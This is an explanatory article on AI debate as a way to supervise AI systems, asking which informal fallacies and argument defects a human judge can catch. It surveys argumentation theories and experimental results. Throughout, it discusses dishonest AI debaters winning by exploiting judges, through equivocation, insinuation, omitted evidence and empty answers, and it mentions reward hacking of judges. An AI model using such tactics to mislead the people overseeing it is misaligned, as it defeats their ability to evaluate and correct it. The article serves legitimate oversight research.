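# Informal fallacies and AI debate: which argument defects a human judge can catch

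## AI debate, its human judge and what counts as catching a bad argument

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge is normally a person with no special knowledge of the subject, though some experiments use an AI judge. The method works only if the debate exposes bad arguments and the judge recognizes that they are bad. Logicians have sorted bad arguments into types since Aristotle, but it is an open question whether those types predict which arguments a judge will catch.

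### The supervision problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers already train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted. If a second AI system points to a few faulty lines, a person can check those lines quickly.

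But the second system may also be mistaken or lying, so someone has to check its criticism too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two systems keep attacking each other's arguments until the dispute comes down to something a person can judge.

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the other debater loses. The judge might be told, for example, to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing". In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins.

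In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving the correct one to an honest debater and an incorrect one to a dishonest debater. Because they know which answer is correct, they can count how often the judge chooses it.

The exchange about Bali leaves out beaches, flight times and most other things that bear on the choice. This is by design, because the full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move. For the same reason, they want a debater to lose for a single exposed flaw, even if the debater's other arguments still stand. They expected some judges to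 find this rule unnatural and keep believing the more convincing point.

They support the idea with a theorem in which a fast algorithm H replaces the judge and answers yes or no to a question q. With one statement x and one reply y, the first debater can force a win when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, meaning that for some x, H outputs yes whatever y the opponent picks. Each further round adds another "for some" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies them. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited,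 never makes an error, whereas human judges do make errors, some of them caused by fallacies.

Length limits keep the debate short enough for a person to follow. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave each debater 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and penalized the judge slightly for every extra round. Under these limits, a debater who spots a flaw has to explain it in a paragraph.

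The judge's verdict is the training signal, so the system learns to argue in whatever way wins. If judges tend to fall for some kind of bad argument, training will produce more of it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study with an AI judge, treats exploitation of the judge as the default outcome with current models unless the protocol restricts the debaters. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without debating them.

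### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They reason that a lie has to fit every fact the opponent might bring up. In one of their examples, two people argue about a picture the judge can't see. The honest debater says that a certain spot is a cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that if it were grass, there would be green above or below it too. The liar needs a new lie for each such reply, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal to the judge.

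The one formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits and an AI judge that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest debater had to commit to a digit in advance and to 74.4% if not. The result suggests that debate can help a judge by improving the choice of evidence. It has little bearing on fallacies, because the debaters offered no reasoning and could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to show.

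*AI safety via debate* (2018) is more tentative about debates in words. It describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, which still contains terms the judge doesn't know. The judge might be able to check that inference by its form alone, or a debater might slip in "a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw" and the opponent might miss it. The paper leaves this as an empirical question. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving added that humans might be poor judges, even of the simplest facts a dispute comes down to. DeepMind's 2025 account names debate as the method its oversight research will concentrate on, and still lists the founding claim as a major focus of current work.

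Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments on how people judge debates. No AI system of the time could debate in natural language, so they proposed that people play the two debaters as well as the judge. Their first question was how well people judge without training. A judge picked at random "might be vulnerable to convincing fallacious reasoning", they wrote, and the debaters would then learn to use it. They guessed that debate corrects a judge's errors if the judge's ability is above some threshold and amplifies them if it is below, but said this was only an intuition.

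They also say that a good test needs an experimenter who knows the true answer, a judge who doesn't, a plausible false answer, and some facts the judge can check. A complete proof of the answer should be too long to fit in the debate. Their own informal attempts show that such a test can easily fail for mundane reasons. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so the misunderstanding was never corrected. In a second debate they let the judge ask questions, and every judge who read the transcript picked the right side.

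### Consultancy

Experimenters usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a single unreliable expert trying to win a person's approval. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, and the judge can ask questions but isn't told whether the assigned answer is correct. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round could give the judge as much text as a debate round. With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

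*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that comparing debate with consultancy can be unfair. A consultant who must defend an answer it would not endorse may do worse than one free to choose, which makes debate look better than it should. This is a real problem for testing whether debate beats the alternatives. It matters less for studying which bad arguments survive, because requiring a consultant to defend a wrong answer shows what a judge can catch without help from an opposing debater.

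### Fallacies and other argument defects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts with a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. A formal fallacy has an invalid logical form, whatever its subject. An informal fallacy is a named type of flaw in an argument's content, wording or context. A standard example is equivocation, the use of one expression in two senses so that an argument seems to hold. In the encyclopedia's example, death is the end of life and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second.

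Theorists disagree about what the traditional fallacies have in common. Some drop the condition that a fallacy must seem to be a good argument, since an argument that fools one reader may not fool another. The condition still matters for debate, because an argument that looks as bad as it is will rarely persuade a judge.

The lists also leave out many mistakes in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that theorists generally think there are too many possible mistakes to list. A debater can omit the one passage that decides the question, or hide an error forty steps into a derivation, and the textbook names fit such cases badly or not at all. "Argument defect" is the wider term for anything that makes an argument fail to support its conclusion, whether or not it has a name.

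A defective argument can still have a true conclusion, and honest debaters argue badly too. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, about two dozen out of 154, and tagged the causes, often several per debate. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 8%, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. These percentages are rough because the debates were so few, but they are evidence against the rule that a debater should lose for one exposed flaw. Michael and colleagues did not ask their judges to apply that rule, reasoning that an honest debater may just have made a mistake.

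Judges can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Irving and Askell warned that tone of voice, eye contact or a long pause could give away a human liar. Michael and colleagues held back each pair of speeches until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer. A judge who used that delay to identify the dishonest debater would give a correct verdict without weighing the arguments. Debate experiments usually report judges' accuracy, which is therefore only a rough guide to how many defects they catch.

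### Three steps of exposure

For a debate to expose a defect, the opponent has to find it, then explain it within the length limit, and the judge has to recognise it and change the verdict accordingly.

Suppose two AIs debate whether a new drug relieves back pain enough for patients to notice, and in fact it doesn't. The dishonest debater argues that a large trial found a significant reduction in pain, and that patients notice a significant reduction in pain. This is equivocation, because "significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation in the trial report but means "large" in the second premise.

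Suppose the honest debater misses this and uses the turn to discuss who paid for the trial. Exposure has then failed at the first step, because the judge never hears about the double meaning. Or suppose the honest debater sees it, but begins by explaining how a significance test works and hits the character limit before getting back to the drug. The judge still has no objection to weigh.

A better turn from the honest debater would explain that in a trial of 20,000 patients, a one-point improvement on a 100-point pain scale can be statistically significant, though patients notice nothing under about ten points. Even after this full explanation, the judge may dismiss the objection as a quibble about a word, or accept it and still vote for the drug because a large trial sounds weighty. The argument and the wrong verdict are the same in all three versions. In a fourth version, the honest debater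 misses the equivocation, and the judge votes against the drug because he distrusts drug companies. That verdict is right, even though neither the debater nor the judge caught the defect.

Each of the following sections uses this division to analyse its cases. It is not standard in research on debate, though other work makes parts of the same distinction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check would pass a false claim from how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

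The steps are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Stronger debaters should find more defects, and better rules can give them more room to explain those defects. Neither helps much if the judge reads a clear explanation and dismisses it. As Irving and Askell put it, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." A judge's impatience can also cause a failure at the second step. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate after a single round. Debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, so neither had yet had a chance to reply.

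No published study appears to test directly whether human debate judges catch some types of fallacy more often than others. Liu and colleagues come closest. They put seven kinds of fallacy into AI debates about detective stories, but their analysis treats the seven as one condition, so it can't show whether a straw man gets past judges more often than a hasty generalisation. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) separates the types. Its test set contains ten kinds of error in advocates' answers, such as taking correlation for causation, and a language model checks whether a simulated justice's next response catches the error. But the justices are also language models, and people may not miss the same errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a more basic difference between human and AI judges. The evidence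 on human judges therefore has to come from experiments designed to answer other questions.

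## How argumentation theory classifies argument defects, and what it predicts

Philosophers built their theories of fallacy to evaluate arguments, so a theory can correctly explain what is wrong with an argument without predicting whether a listener will notice.

Using such a theory to make predictions about AI debate requires an assumption about the judge. A modest one is that a judge catches a defect if the opponent can point it out in a paragraph and the judge can confirm the point from the transcript or from common knowledge. The theories then yield different predictions because they locate the fault in different places: the wording, the premises, an unanswered question, a debater's conduct or the strength of the evidence. The assumption may overestimate judges, who sometimes dismiss objections they could have confirmed.

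### Aristotle's two groups

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* is about a contest that resembles a debate, in which one person defends a thesis and a questioner tries to draw out answers that together imply its opposite. Aristotle lists thirteen ways such a refutation can seem to succeed when it doesn't, six of which depend on language.

The language group includes equivocation and arguments that exploit the ambiguity of "and", such as "five is two and three, two is even and three is odd, so five is both even and odd". Rewriting the premise as "five is the sum of two and three" is enough to expose the error. The other group includes arguments such as "people with a fever are hot, and this man is hot, so he must have a fever". Rewording doesn't help here, because the listener has to know, or hear from someone, that people get hot for other reasons.

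Aristotle thought double meanings were the most common source of false refutations because there are more things than names, so some names must stand for several things. He compared people inexperienced in argument to people looking at something from a distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained their mistakes partly by how small differences in meaning can be.

This suggests that judges will often miss a double meaning on their own but catch it once the opponent states both senses, since checking it only requires knowing the language. For the other group, the prediction depends on the subject. Any judge knows that exercise makes people hot, but few know what can raise the level of a particular protein in the blood. The prediction about double meanings seems least secure when the two senses are similar or technical, as they were in OpenAI's debates about icebergs.

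### Hamblin's attack on the textbooks

Later writers extended Aristotle's list. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole added what is now called hasty generalisation. In 1690 John Locke described several ways of pressing an opponent, including the ad hominem argument and the appeal to ignorance. Locke didn't call them fallacies, but his successors did. By 1961 a standard textbook, Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, explained eighteen informal fallacies.

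In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin called the typical textbook chapter on fallacies "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". He complained that these chapters repeated tradition without much logic or history behind it. He also thought they relied on a poor definition of a fallacy, as an argument that seems valid but isn't. An argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true.

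The definition misses begging the question, because a valid argument can still beg the question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all members of the committee are old Etonians and Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque is an old Etonian. This argument is valid, but if the only way to establish the first premise is to check every member, including Fortesque, it is useless to anyone who doubts the conclusion. If a bylaw restricts membership to old Etonians, the same argument is a good one. The definition's requirement of validity is also too strict, because most good arguments from evidence are not valid in this strict sense.

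Hamblin proposed studying fallacies as faults in a dialogue, which depend on what each side has granted. If he was right, the traditional name of a fallacy should tell us little about whether a judge will catch it. For example, a judge should catch a begged question when the opponent has openly disputed the premise, and miss it when nobody has. Hamblin's criticism of the traditional account seems to have had little effect on teaching. In 2023, David Hitchcock looked at six of the most widely used textbooks and found little improvement, so a judge who took a course on fallacies may well have learned the traditional account.

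### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair wrote *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) partly in response to Hamblin. They replaced validity with three tests: the premises of a good argument must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

Suppose a debater argues that a town should ban cycling in its park. The premise "Accidents doubled last year" is unacceptable if the figure is made up. "The president of the cycling club was once fined for speeding" is irrelevant. "A cyclist knocked over my aunt in May" is relevant but not nearly sufficient.

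The tests cover mistakes that have no traditional name, because failing any of them counts as a fallacy. They also suggest that a judge should find irrelevance easiest to catch, since the reason and the conclusion are both on the page. To see that evidence is insufficient, the judge needs some idea of how much evidence such a claim requires, which is easy to estimate for accidents in a park and hard for a clinical trial. False premises that sound plausible should be hardest to catch. Johnson and Blair define acceptability relative to the audience, so a falsehood that the judge already believes may pass the test.

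T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning* (1980) uses similar tests and adds that a good argument must answer the serious objections to it. If the opponent points out that dogs caused most of the park's accidents and the debater goes on talking about bicycles, the argument fails this test even if everything in it is true. The test suits AI debate well because the opponent supplies the objections, and a judge who knows nothing about the subject can still see that one of them got no answer. An empty answer is much harder to spot, so Damer's test predicts that judges will catch unanswered objections more often than evasive answers.

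Theorists classify the same fallacies differently. Copi treats a bad appeal to authority as irrelevant, while Johnson and Blair treat it as a hasty conclusion, meaning it offers some support but not enough. If irrelevance is easier to see than insufficiency, the prediction about whether a judge will catch the appeal depends on which classification is used. It is probably safer to ask what the judge would need to know to catch the defect in the particular case.

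### Walton's schemes and critical questions

Douglas Walton's approach comes closer to doing this. It starts from argumentation schemes, patterns of everyday argument that are reasonable in some uses and fallacious in others. In the scheme for expert opinion, an expert in some field asserts A, so A is presumably true. New information can overturn this presumption.

Each scheme comes with critical questions. For expert opinion, a version that Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 has six:

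- How credible is E as an expert?
- Is E an expert in the right field?
- What did E actually assert?
- Is E personally reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does E have evidence?

In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) give two arguments that share this scheme. The first is that sneezing can spread viruses because a professor of virology said so. The second is that AI could end the human race because Stephen Hawking was an expert on AI and said so. They count the first as sound and the second as fallacious, presumably because Hawking was a physicist rather than an AI expert. The conclusion about AI may still be true, but it needs better support than his authority.

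When an argument attacks someone's character, the questions to ask are whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether character matters in this kind of dialogue, and whether the speaker wants the person's argument rejected or only given less weight. An opponent can use any of these questions as a ready-made objection.

On this account, a judge's chance of catching a defect should depend on which question has a bad answer. Many judges know that Hawking was a physicist, but hardly any could tell from a transcript whether other experts agree with him, and a dishonest debater can claim that they do. Judges could therefore catch one bad appeal to expert opinion much more often than another, even though a textbook would give both the same name.

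Walton classed some fallacies, including equivocation, begging the question and hasty generalisation, as "sophisms", meaning unfair tactics in a dialogue, rather than tying them to a scheme. These fallacies have no standard set of questions, so an opponent has to work out the objection from scratch. This suggests judges will hear fewer good objections to equivocation than to a bad appeal to authority, which goes against the more hopeful reading of Aristotle.

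### Ten rules for a reasonable discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who worked at the University of Amsterdam, called their theory pragma-dialectics. They describe an ideal discussion in which two parties try to settle a disagreement on its merits, and they define a fallacy as any breach of its rules. In brief, the ten discussion rules are:

1. **Freedom:** let the other party state a position or question yours.
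2. **Burden of proof:** defend your position if asked to.
3. **Standpoint:** attack the position the other party actually took.
4. **Relevance:** defend your position with arguments that bear on it.
5. **Unexpressed premise:** don't invent unstated premises for the other party or disown your own.
6. **Starting point:** don't present something as agreed when it isn't, or deny what you both agreed.
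7. **Argument scheme:** don't treat a position as proved unless you used a suitable scheme correctly.
8. **Validity:** use reasoning that is valid, or that becomes valid once you state the missing premises.
9. **Closure:** give up a position you failed to defend, and drop your doubts if the other party's defence was conclusive.
10. **Usage:** avoid unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording, and interpret the other party's words carefully.

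A straw man breaks the standpoint rule. Suppose one party claims that industrialisation causes global warming, and the other refutes the claim that industrialisation causes all of humanity's ills. The refutation may be flawless, but the first party never made that claim. A threat breaks the freedom rule, and equivocation breaks the usage rule. Some breaches, such as refusing to defend a position, are not arguments.

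A judge can spot a straw man, a refusal to answer or a false report of what both sides agreed by comparing two sentences in the transcript. The rules therefore suggest that judges will be good at catching misconduct towards the opponent, even in subjects they know nothing about. They should be worse at catching breaches of the scheme and validity rules, where they have to assess the reasoning itself. Van Eemeren and his colleagues later tested whether ordinary people find breaches of the rules unreasonable, but they used short dialogues rather than full debates.

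In his later work, van Eemeren says that people in an argument want to win as well as to be reasonable, and he describes fallacies as attempts at persuasion in which the desire to win overrides reasonableness. He wrote that a fallacy "may pass unnoticed" because every fallacy has sound counterparts that use the same kind of move. The incentive to win is especially strong in AI debate, because a dishonest debater who obeyed the closure rule would have to give up the assigned answer as soon as the opponent refuted it, and would lose.

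### The Bayesian account

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford object that arguments of the same form, used at the same point in the same kind of discussion, can still differ greatly in strength. They measure strength by how far the evidence should change a person's degree of belief in the conclusion, and they calculate this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

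Their favourite example is the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. Textbooks use cases like "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". But *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) points out that scientists routinely argue that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects.

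How good the argument about the drug is depends on three numbers: how likely the drug was to be safe before the test, how often the test catches a harmful drug, and how often it raises a false alarm about a safe one. The probability that the drug is safe, given that the test found no harm, is

P(safe | no harm found) = P(no harm found | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(no harm found | safe) × P(safe) + P(no harm found | harmful) × P(harmful)]

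Suppose the drug is as likely to be harmful as safe before the test, and the false alarm rate is 5%, so a safe drug passes 95% of the time. If the test catches 90% of harmful drugs, a harmful one passes 10% of the time. The even prior odds cancel out, so the probability that a drug that passed is safe is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the test catches only 30% of harmful drugs, that probability is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%.

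Suppose 2,000 new drugs are tested, half of them harmful. Of the 1,000 safe drugs, 950 pass either test. With the good test, 100 harmful drugs also pass, so 950 of the 1,050 drugs that pass are safe. With the poor test, 700 harmful drugs pass, so only 950 of the 1,650 that pass are safe. With either test, the debater can truthfully say of a drug that passed, "No harm was found, so the drug is safe."

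The judge's initial confidence also matters. A judge who began 80% sure that the drug was safe should be about 84% sure after the poor test. The test added very little, but the judge ends up confident and could easily attribute that confidence to the argument.

*A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) extends the same analysis to circular arguments and slippery slopes. Each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, so Hahn and Oaksford conclude that the textbook examples are bad because of their content. On this view, a bad argument from ignorance is weak rather than invalid.

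The ghost argument is also unusual in that it infers that something exists from a lack of disproof. Hahn and colleagues argue that even this can be reasonable, and give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser tells you that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This means almost nothing if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. The strength of the inference depends on how complete the records are, and the ghost argument is weak because nobody keeps complete records of attempts to disprove ghosts.

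They also ran two experiments to see whether people respond to these factors. In one, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58, and those from an unreliable source 3.21. The character's earlier belief had a much smaller effect, 4.47 against 4.32, perhaps because the two wordings, "fairly convinced" and "sort of believe", were too similar. Positive evidence scored slightly higher than negative evidence, 4.53 against 4.27.

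In the other experiment, 72 students judged arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, medical notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. The relative strength of positive and negative evidence varied with the topic, and the students found some arguments with the same structure as the ghost argument fairly convincing. For the library, they found the absence of any sign that a book was missing more convincing than the absence of any sign that it was there (6.16 against 4.0).

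These results suggest that people judge weak evidence sensibly when they can see why it is weak. Readers can tell a research body from passers-by in a television interview without help. But the debater who cites the poor drug test won't mention that it misses 70% of harmful drugs. The Bayesian account therefore predicts that judges will catch weak evidence if the opponent tells them how weak it is, and otherwise miss it. The experiments support this only in part. They included no opponent, and they show that people's ratings move in the right direction but not whether they move by the right amount. Hahn and colleagues say that a detailed account of how people evaluate arguments is still missing.

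### Do clear-cut fallacies exist?

Some philosophers doubt that the traditional fallacies are real types of error. If they are right, a theory that sorts arguments by fallacy can predict little.

Gerald Massey's objection comes from formal logic. A logician can show that an argument is valid by translating it into a form that some logical system proves valid. To show that it is invalid, she would have to rule out such a translation in every possible system, including those nobody has invented. By Massey's account, logicians had to class the argument "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" as invalid until Donald Davidson found a translation that worked. He concludes that nobody can show an argument is invalid on logical grounds unless its premises are plainly true and its conclusion is plainly false.

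Maurice Finocchiaro noticed that textbooks contain very few real examples of fallacies. He accepted that people often reason badly, but doubted that they often make the same mistakes. He suspected that many supposed fallacies come from uharitable reading. For example, a critic may accuse someone of inferring a cause merely from the order of two events, when the speaker treated the order as only one clue among several.

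Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, turn these doubts into a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is a strictly invalid inference, it is easy to condemn but hardly anyone commits it. If the definition is loose enough to fit what people actually say, examples are common but many of them are reasonable. For example, someone who gets sick a few hours after eating a strange mushroom and blames the mushroom is inferring cause from sequence, as is someone who recovers from a cold after taking a homeopathic pill and credits the pill. Only the first inference is reasonable, because mushrooms can contain toxins and there is no plausible way for the pill to work.

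Boudry and colleagues make the same point about arguments from ignorance. It is reasonable to doubt stories of satanic cults that sacrifice babies, because so many murders would have left bodies or reports of missing children. It is much less reasonable to reject evolution because of gaps in the fossil record, since fossils form so rarely that we should expect gaps. This fits the Bayesian account closely, and Boudry and colleagues cite Hahn and Oaksford with approval but see no reason to keep the traditional names. In a later essay, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes, Boudry recalls that when he looked for clear-cut fallacies, they were "surprisingly hard to find in real life".

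Trudy Govier answered Massey and Finocchiaro in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* (1987). She argues against Massey that invalidity is the wrong test for a fallacy, since a question-begging argument can be valid and good inductive arguments are invalid. She also thinks people can usually understand an argument well enough to see what kind of support it relies on before a logician formalizes it. She replies to Finocchiaro that poor textbook examples may only show that philosophers are lazy about collecting real ones.

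Govier's example of a chain letter looks like a real and clear-cut case of inferring a cause from the order of events. The letter claims that one man sent out twenty copies and won two million dollars in a lottery, and that a woman who didn't believe in the letter died nine days later. It gives no other evidence that obeying it brings luck or that ignoring it brings misfortune. If the stories were read as unconnected anecdotes, they would give nobody a reason to send the copies.

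There are also larger collections. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence assembled 1,038 passages from online discussions and US presidential debates that other researchers had labelled as fallacies. They complain that such datasets label short pieces of text without examining the reasoning, which is close to the sceptics' objection and makes the collection weaker evidence than it sounds. When critics wrote of "abundant evidence", Boudry replied that they had offered few examples.

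The sceptics seem right that matching an argument to a named fallacy on the list rarely settles whether it is bad. But the chain letter is a counterexample to the claim that there are no clear cases. How common such cases are in ordinary conversation matters less for AI debate, because training could make any kind of argument common if it wins debates.

The sceptics also make the most direct claims about persuasion. Boudry and colleagues think blatant fallacies are rare because they wouldn't impress an average audience. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that sophistry mostly needs "no further exposure" once someone forces it into a distinct form. In their view, suggestion works instead. For example, a speaker mentions that an opponent is on a drug company's payroll and leaves the audience to draw the conclusion. If challenged, the speaker can deny having made any argument.

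So the opponent's best move should be to spell out the hidden inference, which the judge should then reject. Debaters are most likely to get away with a fallacy if they only hint at the inference, or if their argument looks like a good one and differs only in content. Judges may also reject a sound argument because someone has called it a fallacy. Boudry and colleagues note that opponents of evolution accuse biologists of appealing to authority, and that climate sceptics dismiss the expert consensus as an appeal to popularity. A dishonest debater could do the same, and a judge who had memorised a list of fallacies might be easier to fool.

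### The predictions side by side

These predictions about AI debate follow from the theories and the assumption that judges accept objections they can check. The theorists did not make the predictions themselves.

| Account | A judge should catch | A judge should miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Double meanings, once the opponent states both senses | Errors that turn on facts the judge doesn't know |
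| Hamblin | Reliance on a premise the opponent has openly disputed | The same move when nobody has disputed the premise |
| Johnson and Blair | Irrelevant reasons | Insufficient evidence in an unfamiliar subject; false premises the judge already believes |
| Damer | Objections that get no answer | Objections that get a fluent but empty answer |
| Walton | Schemes that fail a question the judge can check | Schemes that fail a question only an expert could answer; tactics with no standard questions |
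| Van Eemeren and Grootendorst | Straw men, evasion and other misconduct visible in the transcript | Misused schemes and invalid steps |
| Hahn and Oaksford | Weak evidence, if the opponent explains how weak it is | Weak evidence whose quality nobody mentions, especially if the judge already agrees |
| Boudry and colleagues | Blatant fallacies, and hidden ones once the opponent spells them out | Insinuation; weak arguments that resemble good ones; false accusations of fallacy |

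Most of the accounts agree that judges will do best when they can check an objection without expert knowledge. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows from the assumption about judges. The accounts' disagreements are more useful as tests. Equivocation should be easy to expose if Aristotle's account is a good guide, but harder to expose than a bad appeal to authority if Walton's questions are what help an opponent. Hamblin and Boudry give reason to expect that knowing a fallacy's traditional name will help very little in predicting whether a judge catches it. Under the Amsterdam rules, a straw man should be easier to catch than a mistaken inference about causes.

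### Defects without a name

None of these accounts treats length itself as a defect. The usage rule comes closest, since it forbids unclear wording, but every sentence of a very long argument can be clear. The Bayesian account does show why length matters. If an argument has forty steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 45%. But neither the judge nor the opponent can use this calculation to find which step is wrong.

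Theorists do have names for leaving out evidence. Mill called one form non-observation, and Johnson and Blair would say that the premises are insufficient. But knowing these names doesn't help a judge who can't see what is missing. Steve Oswald and Thierry Herman argued in 2020 that a speaker who knows more than the audience can exploit the gap by presenting what helps and holding back what doesn't. In AI debate both debaters know more than the judge, so the judge depends on the opponent to bring the missing evidence forward.

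The opponent's own failure to do so is not on the lists either. An honest debater who forgets the best evidence for a true answer commits no fallacy in the traditional sense and may not break any of the ten rules. Yet this kind of omission contributed to nearly half of the wrong verdicts in the human debates that Michael and colleagues examined.

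## Fallacies judged without an opponent: the Amsterdam experiments

People with no training in argumentation usually recognise a blatant fallacy as unreasonable, even when nobody points it out. The main evidence comes from a University of Amsterdam project that ran from 1995 to 2008. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) describes the whole project. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people accept the norms behind the ten discussion rules, not how well they detect fallacies. Still, the ratings show how people react to a fallacy without help from an opponent.

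### Fifty experiments with short dialogues

The project consisted of about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy, all with the same basic design. Participants read short dialogues between two people, A and B, and rated B's last remark from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, A says that Fords drive better, and B replies that A doesn't know the first thing about cars. In another, A recommends a contractor for work on the dikes, and B points out that A's father-in-law owns the firm.

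Other dialogues contained no fallacy and served as a comparison. For example, when a scientist says his research has always been honest, it is fair to reply that he has twice been caught tampering with his results.

The researchers avoided controversial topics and deliberately wrote clear-cut fallacies. They used several dialogues for each type, so that a result wouldn't depend on the wording of a single example. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011), in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*, give the mean ratings, of which these are a selection:

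| Type of move | Fallacious version | Sound comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Threat of physical violence | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Declaring a position beyond discussion | 2.68 | 5.67 |
| Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Abusive personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| False analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
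| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Indirect threat | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Attack on the speaker's circumstances | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| "False, because it would be unwelcome if true" | 3.92 | 4.39 |
| "You do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |

Every fallacy scored lower than its sound comparison, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was the argument that a claim must be false because its truth would be unwelcome. This fallacy resembles reductio ad absurdum, a sound method that refutes a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd result. Participants hardly distinguished the two, partly because they rated the sound version so low. An honest debater who refutes a false claim with a sound reductio might therefore get little credit for it.

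These ratings give little support to the prediction, drawn from the discussion rules, that people would catch misconduct towards an opponent more easily than misused argumentation schemes. A simple average of the published means is 3.1 for breaches of the freedom rule, 3.0 for the burden of proof rule and 3.2 for the argument scheme rule. The comparison is crude because some of the categories overlap. But ratings within the freedom rule alone range from 1.86 to 4.45, so knowing which rule a move breaks doesn't help much in predicting how people will react to it.

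Speakers who refused to defend a claim also scored higher when it was widely accepted as true (3.45) than when it was an ordinary claim (2.72). A dishonest debater with a plausible wrong answer may get the same leniency.

### Three kinds of personal attack

The researchers tested personal attacks most often. In an abusive attack, the speaker calls the other person ignorant, stupid or bad. In a circumstantial attack, the speaker claims that the other person has an interest in the conclusion, as in the dialogue about the contractor. In a *tu quoque* ("you too") attack, the speaker accuses the other person of the same fault. In the Amsterdam example, A criticises B's statistics and B answers that A's own statistics are no better.

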